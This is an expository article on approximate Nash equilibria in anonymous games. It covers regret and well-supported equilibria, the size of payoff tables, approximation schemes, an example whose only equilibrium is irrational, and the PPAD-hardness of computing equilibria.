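# Approximate Nash equilibria and their computation in anonymous games

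## What are approximate Nash equilibria and anonymous games?

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several people each make a choice and each person's reward depends on what everybody chose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only her own choice. In an approximate Nash equilibrium, a player may still gain by switching, but by no more than some small amount ε. In an anonymous game, each player's reward depends on her own choice and on how many others make each choice, but not on who those others are. Choosing between two roads is roughly an anonymous game, since a traffic jam delays a driver equally whoever is in the other cars.

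Computer scientists study approximate equilibria and anonymous games together because each addresses a different obstacle to computing equilibria. Exact equilibria are hard to compute in general (the problem belongs to a class called PPAD, whose hardest problems have no known fast algorithm), and accepting a small error can make the task easier. A game with many players is usually too big to write down, but anonymity shrinks its description to a manageable size. *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2007) gave the first efficient algorithm for approximating mixed equilibria in anonymous games where each player has two choices.

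### Players, payoffs and Nash's theorem

A finite game has n players, each with a finite set of pure strategies. Every combination of pure strategies, one for each player, gives each player a number called her payoff. Payoffs here lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.01 is always one hundredth of the full range. A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each pure strategy. Players draw their choices independently. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player, and it is pure if nobody randomises. A player's expected payoff is the average of her possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability.

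Suppose three people each decide whether to go somewhere or stay at home. A person who stays gets a payoff of 1/2 whatever the others do. A person who goes gets 1 if nobody else goes and 0 otherwise.

If exactly one person goes, nobody wants to switch. The one who goes earns 1 and would drop to 1/2 by staying, while the two who stay earn 1/2 and would drop to 0 by going. This gives three pure equilibria, one for each person who could go alone. No other outcome is a pure equilibrium, because if all three stay, each would rather go, and if two or three go, each person who went would rather have stayed.

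There is also an equilibrium in which all three go with the same probability p. For each person, the probability that both others stay is (1 − p)², so this is her expected payoff from going. She is willing to randomise only if going and staying have the same expected payoff, which requires (1 − p)² = 1/2, or p = 1 − 1/√2, about 0.293. Each person's expected payoff is then 1/2, the same as if she stayed at home. In the three remaining equilibria, one person stays for certain and the other two each go with probability 1/2, which brings the total to seven.

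Other games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, one winning if the sides match and the other if they differ, and whoever has just lost always wants to turn her coin over. Once players may randomise the difficulty disappears. In a note of about a page, the mathematician John Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. A year later Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a more direct proof, which starts from a rule for adjusting any profile:

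- For each player and each pure strategy, compute how much more that strategy would earn her than her current mixture does. If the difference is negative, count it as zero. Call the result the strategy's bonus.
- Add each bonus to the probability of its strategy, then divide all her probabilities by 1 plus the sum of her bonuses, so that they add up to 1 again.

This rule maps the space of profiles continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one profile unchanged. Any such profile is an equilibrium. Each player uses some strategy whose payoff is no higher than her average, so its bonus is zero. If any of her other strategies had a positive bonus, the division would shrink this strategy's probability. The profile is unchanged, so all her bonuses are zero and no strategy does better than her current mix.

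In the go-or-stay game with p = 0.3, going has a payoff of 0.49 and staying has a payoff of 0.5, so a player's average payoff is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.497. Staying has a bonus of 0.003, and the rule lowers the probability of going to 0.3/1.003, or about 0.2991, which is closer to 0.293. The proof does not need repeated steps to converge, and it gives no quick way to find the fixed point.

### Regret and two kinds of approximate equilibrium

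The 0.003 in that calculation is the player's regret: the most she could gain in expected payoff by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. To write it as a formula, let xᵢ(a) be the probability with which player i uses strategy a, and let uᵢ(a) be her expected payoff from playing a for certain against the others' mixed strategies. Then

regretᵢ = maxₐ uᵢ(a) − Σₐ xᵢ(a) · uᵢ(a).

It is enough to compare her average with pure strategies, because a mixture can never pay more than the best strategy in it. A profile is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium if

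regretᵢ ≤ ε for every player i.

With ε = 0 this is Nash's definition. Nash also gave an equivalent condition: a player uses a pure strategy only if it is one of her best. As *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) sets out, the two conditions agree for exact equilibria and come apart as soon as one allows an error. Relaxing the condition on strategies in use gives the ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium, in which

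xᵢ(a) > 0 implies uᵢ(a) ≥ max_b uᵢ(b) − ε, for every player i and strategy a.

Each strategy that a player uses, however rarely, must come within ε of her best one.

In the earlier example, three people each go with probability 0.3. Going yields 0.01 less than staying, and each person sometimes goes, so the profile is well-supported only for ε of at least 0.01. Each player's regret is smaller, 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, because she goes with probability only 0.3. In general, regret is the average shortfall from the best response over the strategies a player uses, weighted by how often she uses them, while the well-supported error is the largest shortfall among them. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so every ε-well-supported equilibrium is also an ε-approximate one.

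The converse fails, sometimes badly. Let one person go for certain, a second go with probability 0.01, and the third stay. When the second person goes she earns 0 instead of 1/2, which is half the entire payoff range. Yet it happens so seldom that her regret is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the other two have no regret at all. The profile is a 0.005-approximate equilibrium, but its well-supported error is 0.5. (An algorithm can still turn a sufficiently accurate approximate equilibrium into a well-supported one, at a cost in accuracy.)

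The literature uses these names inconsistently. Daskalakis (2008), in *An Efficient PTAS for Two-Strategy Anonymous Games*, uses "ε-Nash equilibrium" for the well-supported notion and "ε-approximate Nash equilibrium" for the weaker notion based on regret. Elsewhere, "ε-Nash equilibrium" often means the weaker notion.

### Anonymous games

In an anonymous game all players choose from the same k strategies. What a player faces is a count: a list h = (h₁, …, h_k) of how many of her n − 1 opponents chose each strategy. Player i has a payoff table Uᵢ(a, h), with one entry for each strategy a of her own and each possible count h. If two of her opponents swap strategies, the count stays the same and so does her payoff. When opponents randomise, the count is random too, and her expected payoff from strategy a is

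uᵢ(a) = Σ_h Uᵢ(a, h) · Pr(h),

where Pr(h) is the probability that her opponents produce the count h.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced the idea by asking their colleagues whether they would come to FOCS, a yearly conference on theoretical computer science. The answer depends partly on how many others will come. One person may like a meeting of 200 best, one of 1,000 next and one of 20 least, while another ranks them in the opposite order. Anonymity allows these different preferences, but it doesn't allow a player to care whether her friends in particular will be there. Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, uses the example of commuters who choose between the same routes but value travel time differently. Voting is also an example when only the tally matters, and Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart (2016), in *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies*,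 add auctions.

In an anonymous game, each player can have a different payoff table. Symmetric games are the special case in which all players share one table. The go-or-stay game is symmetric. If one of its three players enjoyed company and earned 1 from going only when both of the others went, the game would still be anonymous but no longer symmetric.

The difference matters for what equilibria look like. Nash showed in 1951 that a symmetric game always has an equilibrium in which all players use the same mixed strategy, as the three people do at 1 − 1/√2. Anonymous games come with no such guarantee. Brandt, Fischer and Holzer (2008), in *Symmetries and the Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibrium*, constructed a counterexample with three players and two strategies, which one can retell in terms of going and staying:

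- Player 2 earns 1 by staying and 0 by going, whatever the others do, so she stays.
- Player 3 earns 1 by going if both others go and 0 if they do not; staying pays her the reverse. Since player 2 stays, player 3 stays too.
- Player 1 earns nothing by staying, and earns 1 by going if the other two made the same choice as each other. They did, so she goes.

Each step is forced, so this is the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, and the players do not all use the same strategy in it. An algorithm for anonymous games therefore has to choose a strategy for each player, rather than find one mixed strategy for everyone. Symmetric games already have an efficient algorithm for finding exact equilibria. Chen, Durfee and Orfanou (2014) note this in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* when they explain why anonymous games are the natural next question.

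### How much there is to write down

A general game with n players and k strategies each has kⁿ pure profiles and needs a payoff for each player at each one, or n · kⁿ numbers in total. With 100 players and two strategies, that is 100 × 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³², which is more than any computer could store. In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends only on her own strategy and on how many of her 99 opponents choose the first strategy. That number runs from 0 to 99, so each player needs 200 payoffs and the whole game needs 20,000.

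For k strategies, the number of possible counts is the number of ways of dividing n − 1 opponents among k options, C(n+k−2, k−1), where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from m. Each player's table therefore has

k · C(n+k−2, k−1)

entries. With 100 players and three strategies this comes to 3 × 5,050 = 15,150 entries per player, still nothing much. With ten strategies it is about 39 trillion. For a fixed k the size of the whole game grows like nᵏ, which is polynomial in the number of players, but the exponent rises with every added strategy. This is why nearly all the results on these games concern many players and few strategies.

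A short description would help little if working out expected payoffs still meant going through every combination of opponents' choices. It does not. With two strategies, one can build up the distribution of the count by adding opponents one at a time. Before any opponent has joined, the number going is 0 for certain. When an opponent who goes with probability q joins, the new probability that m people go is

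(1 − q) × (old probability of m) + q × (old probability of m − 1).

With two opponents who go with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, this gives probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for zero, one and two people going. The third person's expected payoff from going would then be 0.4. For n players the procedure takes on the order of n² arithmetic operations, and a similar one works for any fixed k. Checking whether a proposed profile is an ε-approximate equilibrium is therefore easy, and the difficulty is in finding one.

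### Comparing two crowds

Since a player's payoff depends on others only through the count, two groups of opponents that produce nearly the same distribution of counts are nearly the same to her. The usual measure of "nearly the same" is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any one event. It also equals half the sum of the differences over single outcomes:

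d(P, Q) = max_S |P(S) − Q(S)| = ½ · Σ_h |P(h) − Q(h)|.

The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. It is useful here because, whenever all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, replacing P by Q changes the expected payoff of any strategy by at most d(P, Q), regardless of the specific payoffs.

The go-or-stay game illustrates the bound. When two opponents each go with probability 0.3, the chances that zero, one or two of them go are 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09. At the exact equilibrium probability of 1 − 1/√2, they are 0.5, about 0.414 and about 0.086. The differences are 0.01, 0.006 and 0.004, and half their sum is 0.01. The expected payoff from going also differs by 0.01, the most the inequality allows, because going yields a payoff only when neither opponent goes, and that is the outcome whose probability differs most between the two cases.

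Two groups of opponents can produce the same average number of players choosing an option but lead to different payoffs. Liu compares a pair who each choose an option with probability 1/2 to a pair in which one player always chooses it and the other never does. Both pairs produce one chooser on average. The first pair produces zero, one or two choosers with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, while the second always produces exactly one, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1/2. In the go-or-stay game, going has an expected payoff of 1/4 against the first pair and 0 against the second.

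### What counts as fast

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For approximate equilibria, the running time can depend on both the number of players n and the error ε. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) runs in time polynomial in the input size for each fixed ε, but the exponent may grow rapidly as ε shrinks. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) must run in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε.

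The 2007 algorithm of Daskalakis and Papadimitriou for two strategies is a PTAS that runs in time n^O(1/ε²), where the O hides a constant factor. A year later Daskalakis reduced this to a polynomial in n multiplied by (1/ε)^O(1/ε²). This is still only a PTAS, but ε no longer affects the power of n. The table compares simplified versions of both with a made-up FPTAS. It ignores the hidden constants and takes n³ as the polynomial, so the figures show how the times grow, not actual running times.

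| Number of steps | Kind | n = 100, ε = 0.5 | n = 100, ε = 0.1 | n = 200, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(1/ε²) | PTAS | 10⁸ | 10²⁰⁰ | about 10²³⁰ |
| n³ · (1/ε)^(1/ε²) | PTAS | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 10¹⁰⁶ | 8 × 10¹⁰⁶ |
| (n/ε)³ | FPTAS | 8 × 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 8 × 10⁹ |

The three running times are close together when the error is one half. When it is one tenth, only the FPTAS would finish in a practical amount of time. At that error, doubling the number of players multiplies the time by 2¹⁰⁰ in the top row and by 8 in the other two, because the exponent of n depends on ε only in the top row. An FPTAS can still take exponential time if the error shrinks quickly as n grows. With an error of 2⁻ⁿ, for example, 1/ε is exponential in n, and so is a running time of (n/ε)³.

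Quasi-polynomial time lies between polynomial and exponential time. It has the form n raised to a power of log n, such as n^(log₂ n). At n = 16, n^(log₂ n) and 2ⁿ both equal 65,536 steps. At n = 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, compared with 10⁹ for n³ and 10³⁰⁸ for 2ⁿ. The same growth can appear in 1/ε instead of n. For two strategies, Cheng and colleagues report a running time of a polynomial in n times (1/ε)^O(log(1/ε)). This is polynomial in n for any fixed ε, but if the error has to shrink as the game grows, say to ε = 1/n, the bound becomes n^O(log n), which is quasi-polynomial.

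## How good a substitute for an exact equilibrium is an approximate one?

Economists used approximate equilibria before computer scientists did, and for a different purpose. Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, applied them to cartels. In the model, firms repeatedly choose how much to produce, and their total output sets the price. The firms earn more if they all limit output, but any one firm gains by producing more. If every firm knows which round is last, the cartel collapses. No firm has a reason to limit output in the last round, so none has a reason to do so in the round before, and so on back to the first.

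The cartel can survive if firms are content with strategies close to their best. Radner found that when the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, there are approximate equilibria in which the cartel holds for any given length of time. When there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every approximate equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

*Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) explains the mechanism with a simpler game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, she earns 3 and the other loses 1. Suppose they play 100 rounds, care about their average payoff, and both cooperate until somebody defects, then defect in every later round. A player gains the most from deviating if she defects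 only in round 100, which earns her one extra point, or 0.01 per round on average. Mutual cooperation is therefore an approximate equilibrium with an error of 0.01. In an exact equilibrium, both players defect in every round and earn nothing.

### Is a small regret acceptable?

The simplest defence of approximate equilibria is that changing strategy takes effort. Daskalakis argued in 2008 that if ε can be made arbitrarily small, this effort may outweigh anything a player would gain by switching, so she might as well keep her strategy.

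Another defence is that nobody knows the payoffs exactly. Suppose each payoff in a model is within ε/2 of the true one. In an equilibrium of the true game, no player gains by switching. In the model, a player's current payoff and her payoff from switching can each be wrong by up to ε/2, so she gains at most ε by switching. Every equilibrium of the true game is therefore an ε-approximate equilibrium of the model, as Mailath and colleagues point out, so an analyst who looks at all the model's ε-approximate equilibria will not miss any of the true game's equilibria.

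Tolerating a small regret also makes it more likely that a game has an equilibrium without randomisation, called a pure equilibrium. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, studied general games whose payoffs are drawn independently at random from a continuous distribution. As the number of players grows, the probability that such a game has an exact pure equilibrium tends to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, while the probability that it has a pure ε-approximate equilibrium tends to 1 for any fixed ε > 0.

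These arguments are weak when ε is large. If a player could raise her payoff from 0.5 to 0.8, a switching cost is a poor explanation of why she doesn't. Daskalakis also argued that a regret equal to a significant fraction of the payoffs gives no reason to expect anyone to keep her strategy. At the time, the known polynomial-time algorithms for general games reached only certain constant values of ε, so he asked for a PTAS. A PTAS would also make equilibrium a more believable prediction because, as *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium* (2013) notes, it would show that strategic behaviour could in principle settle into approximate equilibria, even if exact ones are out of reach.

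The size of a regret can also depend on when one measures it. At the start of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting in the final round is worth 0.01, but by round 100 it is worth a full point because only one payoff remains. Mailath and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition, in which each choice must be within ε of the best when the player makes it. For any ε below 1, the only approximate equilibrium under this definition is to defect throughout.

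### What ε is measured in

An error of 0.01 means little without a scale. If a game's payoffs lie between a and b, one can move them to the range from 0 to 1 by replacing each payoff U with

(U − a) / (b − a).

Subtracting a from every payoff leaves regret unchanged, because regret is a difference between two payoffs. Dividing the payoffs by b − a also divides every regret by b − a, so an error of ε on the new scale is an error of (b − a)ε on the old one. Chen and colleagues use the same conversion for well-supported equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs run from −1 to 3, so the regret of 0.01 becomes 0.0025.

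Without a fixed payoff range, any profile could be made to meet the definition by rescaling the payoffs. Dividing all payoffs by 1,000 does not change any player's preferences, but it would turn every profile of a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 into a 0.001-approximate equilibrium.

Rescaling can also hide payoff differences. As Liu notes, if the payoffs span a range of width B, scaling turns a difference of Δ into Δ/B. For example, a player's choices might usually differ by 1 in payoff, but she would earn 1,000 if all her opponents happened to choose the same strategy. On the new scale her usual differences are about 0.001, which is within the error of an algorithm accurate only to 0.01. One extreme entry in a payoff table sets the scale for all the others, even if it is at a count that almost never occurs.

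### A small game with no rational equilibrium

Another drawback of exact equilibria is that their probabilities may be irrational, so a computer cannot write them down as fractions. The go-or-stay game has an equilibrium with the irrational probability 1 − 1/√2, but it also has pure equilibria, which an algorithm could return instead. Researchers already knew that anonymous games with enough strategies can have only irrational equilibria, but the question was open for two strategies until Goldberg and Turchetta (2014) found a three-player example in *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games*.

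Call the strategies A and B. These are the payoffs that Goldberg and Turchetta chose:

| Player and strategy | No opponent plays A | One opponent plays A | Both opponents play A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1, B | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Player 2, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2, B | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Player 3, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 3, B | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities with which the players choose A. Player 1 earns 1 from A unless both opponents play B, so her expected payoff from A is p₂ + p₃ − p₂p₃. From B she expects 1 − (p₂ + p₃)/2. Subtracting, and doing the same for the others, gives each player's advantage from playing A instead of B:

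- D₁ = (3/2)(p₂ + p₃) − p₂p₃ − 1
- D₂ = 1 − (5/4)(p₁ + p₃) + p₁p₃
- D₃ = p₁p₂ + (p₁ + p₂)/2 − 1

In an equilibrium, a player with a positive advantage plays A, one with a negative advantage plays B, and only a player whose advantage is zero can randomise. One can use this to show that every player randomises in every equilibrium.

- If player 1 always plays A, then D₂ is negative and player 2 plays B. That makes D₃ negative, so player 3 plays B as well. But then D₁ = −1, and player 1 wants to switch.
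- If player 1 always plays B, then D₃ is negative and player 3 plays B. Player 2 then prefers A, which makes D₁ = 1/2, and again player 1 wants to switch. So player 1 must randomise.
- If player 2 or player 3 always plays A, D₁ is at least 1/2 and player 1 would not randomise. If player 2 always plays B, player 3 does too, and D₁ = −1.
- If player 3 always plays B, the other two can both randomise only at p₁ = 4/5 and p₂ = 2/3. Player 3 would then earn 8/15 from A and only 4/15 from B, so she switches.

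All three players therefore randomise, and all three advantages are zero. Eliminating p₃ from the first two equations leaves 7p₁ − 7p₂ + 2p₁p₂ = 2. The third equation gives 2p₁p₂ = 2 − p₁ − p₂, and substituting this yields p₁ = 4p₂/3. What remains is a quadratic equation,

8p₂² + 7p₂ − 6 = 0,

which has one positive solution. The only equilibrium is

p₁ = (√241 − 7)/12 ≈ 0.710, p₂ = (√241 − 7)/16 ≈ 0.533, p₃ = (23 − √241)/36 ≈ 0.208.

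Since 241 is not a perfect square, all three numbers are irrational. Rounding them to 0.71, 0.53 and 0.21 changes the advantages to −0.0013, −0.0009 and −0.0037. Multiplying the size of each by the player's probability of playing A gives regrets of about 0.0009, 0.0005 and 0.0008, so the rounded probabilities form a 0.001-approximate equilibrium.

Exact equilibria are also sensitive to payoffs that hardly affect anyone. Goldberg and Turchetta describe a two-strategy game in which half the players want to side with the majority and the other half with the minority. In every equilibrium at least half the players randomise, so many different counts occur with positive probability. A player who randomises must be exactly indifferent, and changing her payoff at any one of these counts would break that indifference. To guarantee an exact equilibrium, an algorithm must therefore look up on the order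 of n² of the game's 2n² payoffs. An approximate equilibrium survives a change to the payoff at one count if that count is very unlikely.

### Bad strategies played rarely

A player can have a small regret and still occasionally play a very bad strategy, as in the go-or-stay game. Liu observes that if she plays this strategy with probability γ and her regret is at most ε, we can conclude only that its payoff is at most ε/γ below that of her best strategy.

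This also limits the argument from uncertain payoffs. Mailath and colleagues give an example in which one of a player's two actions always pays 1 more than the other. If she takes the worse action with probability ε, her regret is only ε. But for small ε, changing the payoffs by at most ε/2 cannot make that action worth taking, so her behaviour is not an exact equilibrium of any nearby game. Every pure ε-approximate equilibrium, however, is an exact equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ by at most ε/2.

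Well-supported equilibria exclude such mistakes, and one can obtain them by cleaning up an approximate equilibrium. Chen and colleagues proved that, given a δ-approximate equilibrium with

δ ≤ ε² / (16kn),

one can compute an ε-well-supported equilibrium in polynomial time. The procedure is short:

1. For each player, find her best strategy against the others' current mixtures. Mark as bad every strategy that pays at least ε/2 less.
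2. Move all her probability on bad strategies to her best one. Do this for every player at once, using the payoffs from the original profile.

To see why this works, suppose a player puts total probability β on bad strategies. If the other players kept their strategies fixed, moving that probability would raise her payoff by at least βε/2. Her regret is at most δ, so the probability moved is small: β is at most 2δ/ε, which is no more than ε/(8kn).

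The others do not stand still, however, and their changes affect her payoffs. Imagine that each opponent draws a strategy as before and replaces it only if it is bad. The chance that any of the n − 1 opponents makes a replacement is below ε/(8k), so none of the player's expected payoffs changes by more than that. The gap between two of her strategies changes by less than ε/(4k), which is less than ε/2. Every strategy still in use was less than ε/2 behind the best one, so it is now less than ε behind. (Chen and colleagues bound the change in payoffs more loosely, by a factor of 2k, which is why k appears in their condition.)

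The argument doesn't use anonymity, and it requires the regret to be smaller than the target error ε by a factor polynomial in n, k and 1/ε. An FPTAS for approximate equilibria would therefore give one for well-supported equilibria. The conversion is much less useful at a fixed error. With 100 players and two strategies, reaching a well-supported error of 0.1 requires a regret of about three millionths. Starting from a regret of 0.001, the bound on the well-supported error would be above 1, so it would guarantee nothing.

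### Small regret does not mean close to an equilibrium

An approximate equilibrium can be far from any exact one, however small ε > 0 is. Suppose every player has two strategies, and the first always gives a payoff of 1/2 + ε while the second always gives 1/2. The only equilibrium is for everybody to play the first. If everybody plays the second instead, each player's regret is only ε, but every probability is as far from its equilibrium value as it can be. This profile is also ε-well-supported, so the stricter definition does not rule it out.

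In *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, Etessami and Yannakakis (2007) studied how hard it is to find a profile close to an exact equilibrium. They call a profile a strong ε-approximation if every probability in it differs by less than ε from the corresponding probability in some exact equilibrium. This is usually contrasted with a weak approximation, which is a point that a given function moves by no more than ε. In the example above, when everybody plays the second strategy, the first has a bonus of ε, and Nash's adjustment rule raises its probability from 0 to ε/(1 + ε). That change is less than ε, so the profile is a weak approximation, but it is far from the only fixed point, where everybody plays the first strategy.

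According to the survey *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008), weak approximation for Nash's rule is essentially the same as small regret, apart from a polynomial change in ε. The survey treats both as meaningful for games. In some other fixed-point problems, weak approximation is useless. For certain random processes, for example, it is easy to compute but gives no information about the probabilities one wants to know.

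A strategy profile close to an exact equilibrium does have small regret. In a game with two strategies, suppose every player's probability is within η of its value in an exact equilibrium. The opponents' choices then change with probability at most (n − 1)η, which can raise the payoff from a player's best strategy by at most that amount and lower her own payoff by at most the same amount. The shift in her own mixture lowers her payoff by at most another η, so her regret is below 2nη. *Strong Approximations and Irrationality in Financial Networks with Financial Derivatives* (2021) gives the general version, in which strong approximations yield weak ones whenever the function satisfies a mild continuity condition.

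In any one game, strategy profiles come close to exact equilibria as their regret shrinks to zero, but how small the regret must be depends on the game. Suppose a player has two strategies, and the payoff from one is always 0.01 higher than from the other. Her regret is then 0.01 times the probability that she plays the worse one, so a regret of at most 0.0001 keeps that probability to at most 1%. If the payoffs differ by only 0.0001, the same limit on regret allows her to play the worse strategy all the time.

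## Why are equilibria hard to compute in general, and what does anonymity change?

Every finite game has an equilibrium, which makes it awkward to prove that finding one is hard. The usual evidence that a problem has no fast algorithm is NP-completeness. The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and much of the difficulty is that there may be none. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) explains why such problems are a poor match for equilibria. If one could translate every formula into a game and read the answer off any equilibrium, then an equilibrium would serve as a short proof that a formula has no solution whenever it has none. Few researchers believe that such short proofs always exist.

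Papadimitriou therefore defined a separate class, PPAD, in the early 1990s, largely with equilibria in mind. The same kind of argument guarantees that every problem in the class has a solution.

### A path with a distant end

If a finite set of points is joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, the points form separate paths and loops. A path that starts at a known point must also end somewhere, because it cannot go on forever or run back into itself.

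The End-of-Line problem is to find such an end when the set is too large to list. The points are the 2ᵇ strings of b bits, and two small circuits describe the arrows. Given a string x, one circuit computes a candidate successor S(x) and the other a candidate predecessor P(x). There is an arrow from x to y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. The all-zero string has an arrow out but none in. A solution is any other string that has an arrow in or out but not both. It may be the end of the path that starts at the all-zero string, or either end of another path.

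With b = 3, number the strings from 0 to 7 and suppose the arrows are 0 → 5 → 3 → 6 and 1 → 4, with 2 and 7 forming a loop. The solutions are 6, 1 and 4, and following the path from 0 reaches 6 in three steps. With b = 100, the path could have 2¹⁰⁰ points, and the circuits give only one step at a time. Nobody knows a method that always finds a solution in polynomial time.

PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-Line. A problem reduces to End-of-Line if we can translate each of its instances into a pair of circuits, and any solution back, in polynomial time. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every problem in the class reduces to it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one complete problem would let us solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

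### Why equilibria belong in PPAD

Nash's adjustment rule supplies the path. In the go-or-stay game, when all three people go with the same probability p, the rule lowers p if it starts at 0.3 and raises it if it starts at 0.2, so somewhere in between it leaves p unchanged. With a single number, one can keep halving the interval to find the place. With many players and strategies there is no such simple method, but there is a path to follow, which Daskalakis and colleagues construct as follows:

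1. Divide the space of profiles into tiny cells, so small that Nash's rule moves all the corners of a cell in almost the same way.
2. Label each corner with the player and strategy whose probability the rule lowers most.
3. Start where everybody plays her first strategy, and move from cell to cell by a fixed rule based on the labels. Each cell has at most one successor and one predecessor, and small circuits can compute both.
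4. The path can stop only at a cell where all the strategies of some player appear among the labels.

At such a cell, each of that player's strategies has a corner where Nash's rule does not raise its probability. The corners are close together, so the rule does not raise any of her probabilities noticeably anywhere in the cell. Her probabilities add up to 1, so none can fall noticeably either. Her labels marked the largest falls in the whole profile, so the other players' probabilities also hardly fall, and therefore hardly rise. Since Nash's rule barely moves the profile, the profile's regret is small.

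This argument puts the problem in PPAD but doesn't give a fast algorithm, because the path may pass through exponentially many cells. It also concerns approximate equilibria. Games with three or more players may have only irrational equilibria, so Daskalakis and colleagues make the permitted error part of the input.

### Games that do arithmetic

Proving that the problem is PPAD-complete also requires turning any problem in the class into a game. Daskalakis and colleagues did this by building games that carry out calculations. A player with two strategies, 0 and 1, can represent a number by the probability that she plays 1.

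A game can copy a number x, the probability that player X plays 1, to another player, V. Let v be the probability that V plays 1, and add a third player, W, whose expected payoff is x if she plays 0 and v if she plays 1. V earns 1 for playing differently from W, and 0 otherwise. If v were larger than x, W would play 1 and V would respond with 0, so v would be 0, a contradiction. If v were smaller than x, W would play 0 and V would respond with 1, so v would be 1, also a contradiction. So v = x in every equilibrium. Changing W's expected payoff from playing 0 to x/2 gives v = x/2, and other changes to the payoffs give addition and comparison.

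A network of these small games can compute a function of the kind in Brouwer's theorem and feed the result back into its inputs. Its equilibria then correspond to the function's fixed points, which are PPAD-complete to find. A game that compares two numbers can give any output when they are equal, so Daskalakis and colleagues run the calculation at many nearby points and average the results. Finally, they divide the network's players into three groups and let one player act for each group, which proves that the problem is PPAD-complete with only three players.

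A few months later, Chen and Deng proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. Researchers had expected two-player games to be easier, since these always have rational equilibria and the Lemke–Howson algorithm usually solves them quickly in practice. Together with Teng, Chen and Deng also showed that the two-player problem stays PPAD-complete even when the allowed error is one over a polynomial in the number of strategies k. General two-player games therefore have no FPTAS unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, though a PTAS was still possible.

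### How long might the search take?

PPAD-completeness doesn't tell us whether a hard problem takes slightly more than polynomial time or exponential time. For sharper bounds, researchers assume the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD: solving End-of-Line takes time

2^Ω̃(M),

where M is the combined length of the two circuits. The tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than M by a power of log M.

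ETH for PPAD is named after an older hypothesis about satisfiability, which algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes these algorithms. For formulas with v variables and a fixed number of variables per clause, they take time 2^O(v · log log v / √(log v)), whereas the older hypothesis required an exponent proportional to v. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not directly contradict ETH for PPAD, because the tilde in its bound already allows savings of that size. But ETH for PPAD is still unproved, and the refutation of the older hypothesis is a reason not to treat it as fact.

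### Two players with many strategies

Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has a simple approximate equilibrium. For a fixed error, this gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm for finding one.

Take an exact equilibrium in which the players use mixtures x and y. Draw t pure strategies at random from x, and let x′ be the mixture that gives each draw weight 1/t. Make y′ from y in the same way. The payoff of any pure strategy against y′ is an average of t random payoffs, so by a standard bound it differs from its payoff against y by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−tε²/2). There are k such averages for each player, and there is a positive chance that all 2k are accurate once

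t > 2 ln(4k) / ε².

Every strategy in x′ was drawn from x, so it is a best response to y. Switching from y to y′ lowers its payoff by at most ε/2 and raises the payoff of any other strategy by at most ε/2. The same holds for the other player, so (x′, y′) is a well-supported ε-approximate equilibrium. With a million strategies and ε = 0.1, each player needs only about 3,040 draws.

The strategies x and y are unknown, but an algorithm can check every pair of lists of t strategies. There are at most k²ᵗ pairs, so the running time is k^O(log k/ε²). This search uses the same candidates for every game of a given size. *Sharp Bounds for Selector Advice and Oblivious Equilibrium Search* (2026) shows that, for large k, about k^(0.35 · log₂ k / ε²) candidates are enough, and that the exponent cannot be reduced by more than a factor of about four. To do much better, an algorithm has to use the payoffs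 to choose its candidates.

Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, assuming ETH for PPAD, there is a constant error for which finding an approximate equilibrium in two-player games with k strategies per player takes at least k^((log k)^(1−o(1))) time, where o(1) tends to zero as k grows. This nearly matches the running time of the sampling method and, under the same assumption, rules out a PTAS. The constant is small, so the smallest error that polynomial-time algorithms can achieve remains unknown.

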